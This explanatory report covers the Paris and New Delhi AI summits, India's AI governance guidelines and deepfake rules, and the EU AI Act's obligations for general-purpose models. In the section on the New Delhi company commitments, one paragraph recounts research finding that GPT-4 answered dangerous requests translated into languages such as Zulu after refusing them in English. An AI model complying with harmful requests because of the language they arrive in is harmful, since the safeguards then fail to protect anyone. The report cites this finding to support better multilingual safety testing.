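|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | "Founding members have launched" a platform and incubator | Nothing, unless it was a founding member |
| Energy | They discussed AI's energy use and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency | Nothing |
| Work | They "recognize the need" to study AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories | Nothing by any fixed date |
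| Global governance | They reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Keep a promise it had already made at the UN |
| Safety | They will "keep addressing" risks to information integrity and continue work on transparency | Decide for itself |

The statement is soft law, and shallow even by the standard of the Bletchley Declaration, which described a specific danger. One paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the statement does not contain the words "frontier", "catastrophic" or "threshold".

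The signatories addressed fragmentation, saying they wanted to align existing governance efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". They acknowledged the work of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, but did not say which should lead on anything. A government could therefore sign and keep working through whichever of these bodies it preferred.

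Reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the list grew. When France released the statement on 11 February, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission had signed. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported this as 60 signatories "so far". After the summit, Climate Action counted 63, of which 61 were countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. Some reports, including the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, mistook the 60 signatories for 60 countries.

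### Vance's speech

JD Vance, who had been vice president of the United States for three weeks, spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025); his subject was "AI opportunity". He made four points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
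2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs and make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Most of his examples of bad regulation were European. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and said its data protection law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies. He also warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which his audience understood to mean China.

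His most interesting argument was that large companies often ask for safety regulation, so governments should consider whether it would protect the public or protect those companies from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a big developer can afford compliance staff and a start-up may not be able to. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on safety, but the Future of Life Institute, which has no AI product to protect, went further and urged countries not to sign such a vague statement.

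Vance left room for international rules. He said that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that help AI development instead of strangling it, and RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes him as denying that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Kratsios was much blunter a year later in New Delhi, where he totally rejected global governance.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of precautionary European regulation. But the European speakers shared some of his priorities. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who spoke after Vance had left, also talked mainly about investment and adoption. Macron wanted less red tape too, though DW reported that he insisted trust in AI required regulation. The main dispute was over whether American companies should have to follow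 the EU's existing digital rules.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks also mentioned multilateralism, according to a Financial Times report that Unique Tokens reproduced as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

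*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential risk but includes the other two. These accounts are second-hand but consistent with one another and with Vance's speech.

In a letter to another member of the House of Lords on 24 July, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated Britain's official reasons for not signing the statement. The government agreed with much of it, she wrote, but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

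Britain's complaint about security is more convincing than its complaint about governance. Governments at Bletchley had discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Paris statement has nothing comparable. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written and promoted, was no clearer about global governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is almost the opposite of the official complaint.

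Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The prime minister's office denied it, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain may have had both motives.

### Why China and India could sign

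India had helped to write the agenda, so a refusal to sign the statement would have been very strange. Modi co-chaired the summit, an Indian official co-chaired the governance group, and India was due to host the next meeting. In his speech, Modi called for wider access to AI, especially in poorer countries, and access is the first priority in the statement.

China, the main American rival in AI, signed the Paris text, which CSIS thought notable, though China had also accepted the Bletchley Declaration. The text suited China in several ways. The signatories supported a dialogue and a scientific panel at the UN, where China has a seat and the United States cannot decide who takes part. They promised help for developing countries, favoured open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", and named the World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones. In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang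 Guoqing offered to work with other countries on development and security and to share China's achievements in AI.

The statement also says that AI should be "human rights based", a phrase that governments interpret very differently. China could accept the phrase because no one would check what it did afterwards. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it shares a norm on human rights with the European signatories.

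### The money and the new bodies

The most concrete product of the summit was Current AI, a nonprofit foundation that aims to build free and open alternatives to the big companies' AI. Its backers were announced on the first day (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Current AI (2025) listed the French government, Google, Salesforce and the Ford and MacArthur foundations among its core partners. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly, "It's got a mandate, it's got funding".

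The funding has grown little since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported in July 2026 that commitments had passed $400 million, roughly the figure announced seventeen months earlier. France had provided €100 million in seed money. The foundation hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, so commitments stood at about 16 per cent of its target.

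Current AI had also only just started spending. In June 2026 it announced $3.2 million in pilot grants, less than 1 per cent of the money committed, for projects to preserve local cultures in sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab region and the Brazilian Amazon. In early July it released a catalogue of open-source AI. According to Willison's *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), the catalogue covered 421 products in detail, with another 24,400 items still to sort. It could help funders see what is missing, but a public alternative to the leading models would cost far more than Current AI has.

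France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the support of 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia and IBM. UNEP said its job was to bring these groups together for dialogue and joint projects to make AI less harmful to the environment. Membership of such a coalition does not oblige a company to use less energy. The International Energy Agency made a more specific promise, to collect data on how much electricity AI needs through an observatory that its director said would open on 10 April 2025.

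These sums are tiny compared with the commercial pledges. The €109 billion that Macron announced for France is about a thousand times the French state's contribution to Current AI. It included an expected €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. Von der Leyen announced another €200 billion for Europe, with €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion to come from the Commission's initiative. Such pledges are easy to inflate because they can include projects investors had already planned. Even so, the summit did much more to promote Europe to investors than to create public institutions.

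### A broken consensus or a thin one

Many people who worked on AI safety left Paris believing that the summit had broken a consensus reached at Bletchley and Seoul, and there is good evidence for this view. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the French summit, but the Paris statement doesn't mention them. The two governments that had done most to test frontier models refused to sign the statement. Several companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised, but CSIS observed that none presented its framework at the summit and that they used the event to show new products.

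Writing in *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the safety framing but thought Paris had missed an opportunity for global governance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the statement as building on the earlier declarations. The statement does refer to Bletchley and Seoul, but it adds nothing to what those summits agreed about severe risks.

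The earlier consensus had been thin. Governments at Bletchley had identified a danger without agreeing what to do about it, and China had dropped out by the Seoul summit. Britain and the United States had both changed governments since then. The earlier agreements carried no penalty for leaving, so they did little to hold new governments to their predecessors' positions.

The behaviour of the other governments supports this too. Dozens of them signed a statement that omitted severe risks. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany were among them, though all four had accepted detailed language on the subject nine months earlier. France may have left these risks out in the hope of winning an American signature, which would make the omission weaker evidence of what the others believed, but they still signed after it was clear that the United States would not.

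The thresholds are the main exception, because governments had planned that work and the Paris summit interrupted it. Joint testing of models continued, and both the United States and Britain took part.

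## The New Delhi summit and India's own rules, 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, becoming the first host from the Global South (loosely, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). By the end, the United States and China had endorsed the same declaration, a group of AI companies had made new promises, and India had launched several voluntary platforms. The Indian government had decided three months earlier that India did not need a general AI law, but strict new rules on deepfakes took effect on the last day of the summit.

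### What India wanted

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had mostly discussed how developers could build powerful models safely. India wanted them to discuss whether AI reaches farmers, patients and schoolchildren, and who controls the chips and data behind it. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes this as a "third way" between the visions of the major AI powers. According to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, India also wanted investment and a reputation as a trusted partner of the United States.

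The organisers chose three themes, which they called sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, called chakras, prepared proposals on human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The declaration has a section on each group's subject.

The New Delhi summit was by far the largest in the series. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and more than 20 heads of state or government attended. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) to about 600,000 from Singh and colleagues, with the consultancy The Asia Group (2026) putting the figure at more than 500,000. DGA Group's figure of 300,000 counts registered delegates, which may explain part of the difference. S. Krishnan, the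 top official in India's technology ministry, said the government had deliberately made the summit open so that more people could hear leading thinkers on AI.

### The wording of the declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text, which has seven sections, or pillars. In each, the endorsers make a general statement about the value of AI and then mention one or more voluntary initiatives.

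| Pillar | Initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that have worked | "take note of" it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and advice | "recognize the development of" it |
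| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note of" both |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" that the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook |

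The governments recognised only that someone was developing the Trusted AI Commons, though "recognize" sounds warmer than the neutral "take note of". The efficiency principles come closest to addressing the endorsers' own behaviour, but the governments wrote that the principles "would guide us", which is weaker than a promise to follow them.

In fewer than a thousand words, the text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. It never uses "safety" or "risk". The endorsers called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis of public trust, and recognised the importance of security, industry's own voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They named no danger, and did not make clear whether they meant protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting people from AI systems.

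Some accounts credit the declaration with more than it contains. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, and Singh and colleagues describe it as centred on inclusive and ethical governance. The text does not contain the words "ethical", "inclusive" or "transparency", and it does not mention human rights or the United Nations. The endorsers' only direct statement about what they will do next is "we will work to foster shared understanding", which a government could do by attending the next summit.

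### Settled before the leaders arrived

European Union documents trace the last weeks of the drafting. The European Commission negotiates such texts for the EU but needs approval from the member states' governments, which meet in the Council of the EU. On 15 January, the Council recorded the Commission's plan to join the talks (Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026)). On 10 February, national officials received a "revised" draft (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). Three days later, the same draft went to delegations as the version the Commission would endorse (Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026)).

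The final declaration differs from that draft only in trivial ways. It corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to "centred", adds a comma, and removes a blank space meant for the number of countries. The draft already contained all the initiatives, the verbs and the uses of "voluntary".

Governments had therefore stopped negotiating the wording at least six days before the summit opened, and none of its roughly 500 sessions changed the text. Nolan reported that the declaration was expected on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday. Since the wording was the same, the delay probably had more to do with collecting endorsements.

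The more important changes came earlier, during the negotiations. The working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" to help countries in the Global South test AI systems, and this became the Trusted AI Commons. "Inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, is also absent from the final text. DGA Group thinks governments softened some passages under external pressure, but does not say whose. The most likely source is the United States, because it had reportedly objected to language on inclusivity in Paris and had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, but this is an inference.

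DGA Group reported that the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support for particular initiatives that it thought duplicated work at the UN. Member states still had to approve the endorsement through a special procedure for non-binding instruments, and the Council of the EU recorded a decision to handle the approval in writing.

On 20 February, the European Commission announced in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would endorse the declaration. It presented the endorsement as part of the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios rejected global governance the same day, but the word "governance" does not appear in the declaration, so neither side had to give way.

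### Who endorsed it

Eighty-eight parties had endorsed the declaration when India released it on 21 February. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number on an early AI Impact Summit list. Costa Rica and Guatemala raised it to 91 by early March, the figure in Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future*. Colombia was the ninety-second party. Singh and colleagues write in one place of 92 countries plus the two organisations, but this counts the organisations twice, since India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries.

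The list is unusual in that it includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel, along with all the G7 countries and all 27 EU members. China is also on it, though few Chinese people took part in the summit. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026), from a British industry body for open technology, states that China was not represented, while DGA Group reported a limited presence. The summit's dates may partly explain the low turnout, since Chinese new year fell on 17 February.

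Several large countries did not endorse the text, including the G20 members Argentina, South Africa and Turkey, as well as Nigeria, Pakistan, Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia. Nigeria and Turkey had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration. The African Union Commission, which signed in Paris, did not endorse this text either. If 118 countries took part, at least 28 of them did not endorse it.

Africa is the most awkward gap in the list of endorsers, because India presented the summit as a voice for the Global South. Only twelve of the continent's 54 countries endorsed the text: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The other governments did not necessarily object. Some may not have sent anyone with authority to agree, or may not have thought the text worth the paperwork. Because the text required nothing of anyone,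 objections to its content are a less likely explanation for the absences.

### The companies' promises

On 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed them, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India. None of the eleven is Chinese. The seven North American companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

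The companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems. A developer can sort millions of conversations by type of work, such as writing code or drafting contracts, and release the totals without identifying anyone. Kumar (2026) reports in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies may publish the statistics themselves or through international collaborations, and that Vaishnaw expected the statistics to show governments which skills workers will need. A few companies now hold much of the best evidence on how AI affects jobs.

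Anthropic had published regular reports on the use of its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT conversations that September, so both could probably keep the promise by continuing to publish such research. For a company that has never released such figures, publishing them would be a real change, particularly if it broke the numbers down by country.

The companies also promised to improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a massive step forward, because existing tests cover languages so unevenly. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Translating an English benchmark is not enough. The paper gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in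 India and much rarer in the West, so a medical test written for American patients and translated into Hindi may contain hardly any of the questions Indian patients would ask about it.

Testing AI models in different languages matters for safety as well as usefulness. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, often answered dangerous requests translated into languages such as Zulu, even though it refused the same requests in English. A company that tests its safeguards only in English can miss this weakness.

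Bhatia and colleagues warn that companies could still treat the promise as a formality. They want local speakers and specialists to help write the tests, independent researchers to run some of them, and companies to publish detailed results and explain how they acted on them. The published commitments leave these choices largely to the companies.

The usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has missed a deadline. The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's reporting framework for AI developers. On languages, Anthropic announced at the summit that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. But the commitments do not set a minimum number of languages or specify how detailed the statistics must be, so a company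 that published one chart and one new test could reasonably claim to have complied.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. That is a fair criticism of the declaration and the new commitments, but the companies' Seoul commitments on severe risk remained in place.

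### The Charter and the two commons

India promoted the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI as the summit's main result on access. The charter is a voluntary framework to promote access to basic AI resources, such as computing power and data, and to support local innovation. The Asia Group described it as "committing nations to expand affordable access", which is too strong for a framework that governments called non-binding.

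The Charter also had much less support than the declaration. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues, compared with the 92 that supported the declaration, which took note of the Charter. Roughly three-quarters of the declaration's supporters therefore did not join the Charter. Some may have shared the EU's worry about duplication, and others may not have wanted to be expected to pay for poorer countries' computing.

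To widen access, India's government offers researchers and start-ups cheap use of about 38,000 AI chips and announced 20,000 more at the summit, according to OpenUK. Singh and colleagues give a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked in his New Delhi speech for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries build such capacity. The declaration does not mention his fund or any other funding.

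The Trusted AI Commons is meant to bring together tools, benchmarks and advice that any country can use to check AI systems. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a list of summit documents on the Indian government's website, includes a framework for it. However, DGA Group noted in late February that the collection had not yet opened to the public. OpenUK wanted a clearer commitment to open source. This matters because a health ministry in Ghana or Peru can adapt a testing tool only if its licence allows this.

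The Trusted AI Commons also overlaps with the international network of AI safety institutes, which published joint guidance on testing in July 2026. India is not one of the network's ten members. The network could develop methods that the commons then makes available to countries without their own institutes, but the two could also publish advice that differs for no good reason. Neither needs the other's permission, so the outcome depends on whether the people running them choose to cooperate.

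The Global AI Impact Commons got further, opening at the summit as a website of AI projects that had already produced measurable benefits. Each project is described in the same format so that officials can compare them. One entry covers Adalat AI, whose software transcribes hearings in Indian courts. According to the entry, the system could work in African countries with a similar legal tradition because it needs modest resources. Singh and colleagues report that a pilot there has begun. This is a sensible use of a summit, since a court official in Kenya would otherwise have little reason to know what a court in Kerala has tried.

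The same essays identify two weaknesses in the website. It needs permanent staff and money, or it will soon be out of date. It also collects successes, and its creators would learn more by including projects that failed or caused harm. An official who sees ten successful chatbots for farmers cannot tell whether another ninety were useless. Private researchers have the same problem with published case studies, but governments could require honest reports on projects they paid for.

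### A trade fair with a declaration attached

Attendees disagreed more about whether the New Delhi summit mattered than about what happened there. Participants writing for Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and some policymakers told Nolan they had the same impression.

Vaishnaw said India could expect more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The industrial group Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035, so most of that money cannot arrive within two years. Microsoft's $50 billion pledge covered the whole Global South and repeated commitments the company had already made. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, in a ceremony alongside the summit.

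Among civil society critics, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that India gave campaigners and academics more room than earlier hosts. Their own side event drew over 400 people. But they found little connection between these discussions and the government decisions, and they report that civil society could not attend on the day the leaders spoke. The exclusion was apparently selective, since OpenUK's chief executive was among the 7,000 people in the hall. She still came to a similar conclusion, as the leaders' conversations included sixteen heads of large companies and no one from civil society. She thought fewer people had taken part in the key discussions than at Bletchley, which had only a hundred guests.

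The dates of the drafts support these critics. Governments had finished the text at least six days before any campaigner spoke at the summit. Organisations that want to influence the Geneva declaration will have to find out who is drafting it in the spring of 2027.

Hickok and colleagues also point out that nobody checks whether participants keep their promises. The series has no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no agenda that lasts longer than a year. Switzerland confirmed only in New Delhi that it would host in 2027. A new host wants its own theme and launches, and has little reason to audit the previous summit. Marília Maciel, whose criticism appears in Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, argues that this has already produced too many charters, coalitions and platforms with too little follow-up, while governments neglected the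 UN's work on the same subjects.

Amnesty International objected to the content, criticising governments for adopting no enforceable measures against biometric surveillance, predictive policing or opaque decisions by public agencies, according to Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned the summit that freely available biological models could help people create new pathogens, and called for an international body like the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog. OpenUK suspected a commercial motive, because open models compete with his company's. Even so, he was asking for stronger international oversight than any government put into the text.

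India's defenders make a stronger case on participation than on content. Singh and colleagues argue that India proved a country outside the small group of frontier developers could set the agenda and win broad support for it. They are right about the agenda. Farming, schools and local languages went from side issues at Bletchley to main subjects in New Delhi, and it will be difficult for Switzerland to drop them. Supporters of open technology were also pleased, because governments wrote that open-source AI can help useful applications spread.

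The other main argument is that the United States and China endorsed the same text a year after the Americans had refused to sign in Paris. Brookings read the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington would accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules or new institutions. The endorsement has some value, since a summit series without the United States would struggle to deal with frontier AI at all. But the two countries had already agreed on a text at Bletchley that accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, whereas in New Delhi they agreed that its benefits should be shared. More countries endorsed the New Delhi text, but without reaching a common position on any more of the hard subjects.

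### India's own AI guidelines

India's technology ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had drafted them. The committee set out seven principles, or sutras, including "innovation over restraint". It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws could deal with many of the risks.

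| Existing law | How it can apply to AI |
|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, 2000 | Impersonation and illegal content online, and the duties of platforms |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Defective products and misleading claims |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Use of personal data without consent, including to train models |
| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code of 2023 | Fraud and other crimes that someone commits with AI |

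A good argument for this approach is that fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal uses a cloned voice, and courts already know how to deal with it. A detailed law written for one generation of AI may also fit the next one badly.

Existing laws leave gaps, however, some of which the committee acknowledged. The Information Technology Act protects platforms that follow certain rules from liability for what their users post. Parliament designed this protection for companies that carry other people's content, and the committee doubted that it should cover systems that generate content themselves. Copyright is also unsettled. In December 2025, a separate government committee proposed letting developers train models on any work they had lawfully obtained but requiring them to pay royalties to the creators.

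The data protection law is also less complete than it looks in the table. Parliament passed it in 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies up to eighteen months to meet the main duties. One of the most important laws in the committee's argument was therefore not yet fully in force when the summit opened. The law also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes much of what developers collect from the internet.

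### The deepfake rules and the safety institute

India has been much stricter about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. On 10 February 2026, the government amended the rules under the Information Technology Act. Platforms must now label AI-generated content and remove illegal material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The amendments took effect on 20 February, while delegates at the summit were endorsing "industry-led voluntary measures". DGA Group called the amended rules among the strictest in the world and thought other countries might copy them.

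These rules cover a narrow area but demand a lot. A platform has to reorganise its staff and software to meet a three-hour deadline, whereas it could ignore everything in the New Delhi Declaration. Unlike the voluntary texts, the rules also encourage platforms to delete too much. Three hours is very little time to check whether a video is fake, satirical or true, and a platform that risks losing its legal protection has good reason to delete it before finding out. The government regulates the particular harms that worry it most and leaves the development of models almost alone. It was also considering age limits for social media, so its light approach to AI in general does not reflect a dislike of regulation.

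That leaves frontier models mainly to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. It works through a central office and a group of universities and research institutes, and its tasks include developing tests and studying risks in Indian conditions. The November 2025 guidelines gave it the job of advising on safety, alongside a new group of senior officials to coordinate policy and a committee of experts to support them. No law lets the institute demand access to a model or stop its release. The British institute also lacks these powers, but it has far more experience of testing frontier models.

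### Efficient AI and Indian water

India's treatment of its data centres is an early test of whether the summit's voluntary principles affect policy. The government endorsed the Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI, which promote systems that use energy and water carefully. The same week, it welcomed plans for some of the country's largest data centres.

An Indian data centre consumes about 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity, according to Adarsh Ranjan in the collection by Singh and colleagues. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site like the one OpenAI and Tata hope to build would need around 25.5 billion litres a year. Most existing centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which he describes as the country's most water-stressed cities. A government think tank estimated in 2019 that almost 600 million Indians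 faced high to extreme water stress.

The government has encouraged construction with a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian data centres. It could have made the tax break conditional on the data centres recycling water or being built outside the driest districts. Ranjan argues that such conditions are cheapest to impose before construction starts. When he wrote in April 2026, India had no binding sustainability requirements for data centres.

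## The EU AI Act and its influence on other countries' laws

The European Union wrote a new law to regulate AI, whereas India's government concluded that existing laws could handle many of the risks. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states and lets regulators fine companies that break the rules. A binding law was unusual at the time, because most other initiatives around the world were ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

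The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. As of December 2026, developers of large models must already comply, while sellers of hiring software have another year to prepare.

### Four levels of risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides uses of AI into four groups. The rules for a product depend mainly on its use, and much less on its technology.

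| Group | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions, building face databases from images scraped off the internet | Nobody may sell or use such a system, with a few exceptions |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants, assessing credit, controlling a safety function in a medical device | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a formal check before sale |
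| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Almost nothing |

High-risk systems require most of the compliance work. A company that develops software to rank job applicants, for example, must work out how the software could harm people and reduce those risks, examine its training data for bias, and write technical documentation that a regulator can follow. The software must keep logs, and a person must be able to overrule it. Before selling it, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements, and registers the software in an EU database. An employer that buys the software must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of it, and tell applicants that it is being used.

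For hiring software and most other uses on the high-risk list, the developer does the conformity assessment itself. It can also decide that its product is not high-risk, for example because the software only performs a narrow clerical task. It must record its reasons, which a regulator can ask to see. Self-assessment keeps costs down, but it makes much of the system depend on companies judging their own products honestly.

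The act covers anyone who puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use in the EU. If a firm in Chicago uses AI to screen applications for a bank in Frankfurt, the act applies to it even though its servers and staff are in the United States. Military and national security uses are exempt.

The largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, are for prohibited uses. Most other breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent, and giving regulators false information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. The higher figure applies, except for small firms, which face the lower one. A model developer with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million under the 3 per cent limit.

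### Duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can draft a poem or assess a loan application, so its developer can't know in advance which risk group its uses will fall into. Lawmakers therefore gave the developers of such models separate duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission defines these models in its guidelines as ones that can generate language and were trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are excused from the first two duties.

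The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and open-source developers of such models lose their exemption. The developer must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

The amount of calculation can be estimated with a simple formula:

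training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the international network of safety institutes chose for its first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations, nearly four times the threshold.

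The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of its danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

### The Code of Practice

The act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing is voluntary.

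The safety chapter adopts the central promise of the Seoul commitments, that each company would write a framework for severe risks. Signatories must send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, they must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

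Two other requirements in the code address weaknesses of the Seoul text. The Seoul text let companies decide whether outsiders would test their models, but the code requires them to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

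The European Commission writes on its web page about the code that developers "can rely on this chapter to comply" with the duties on systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

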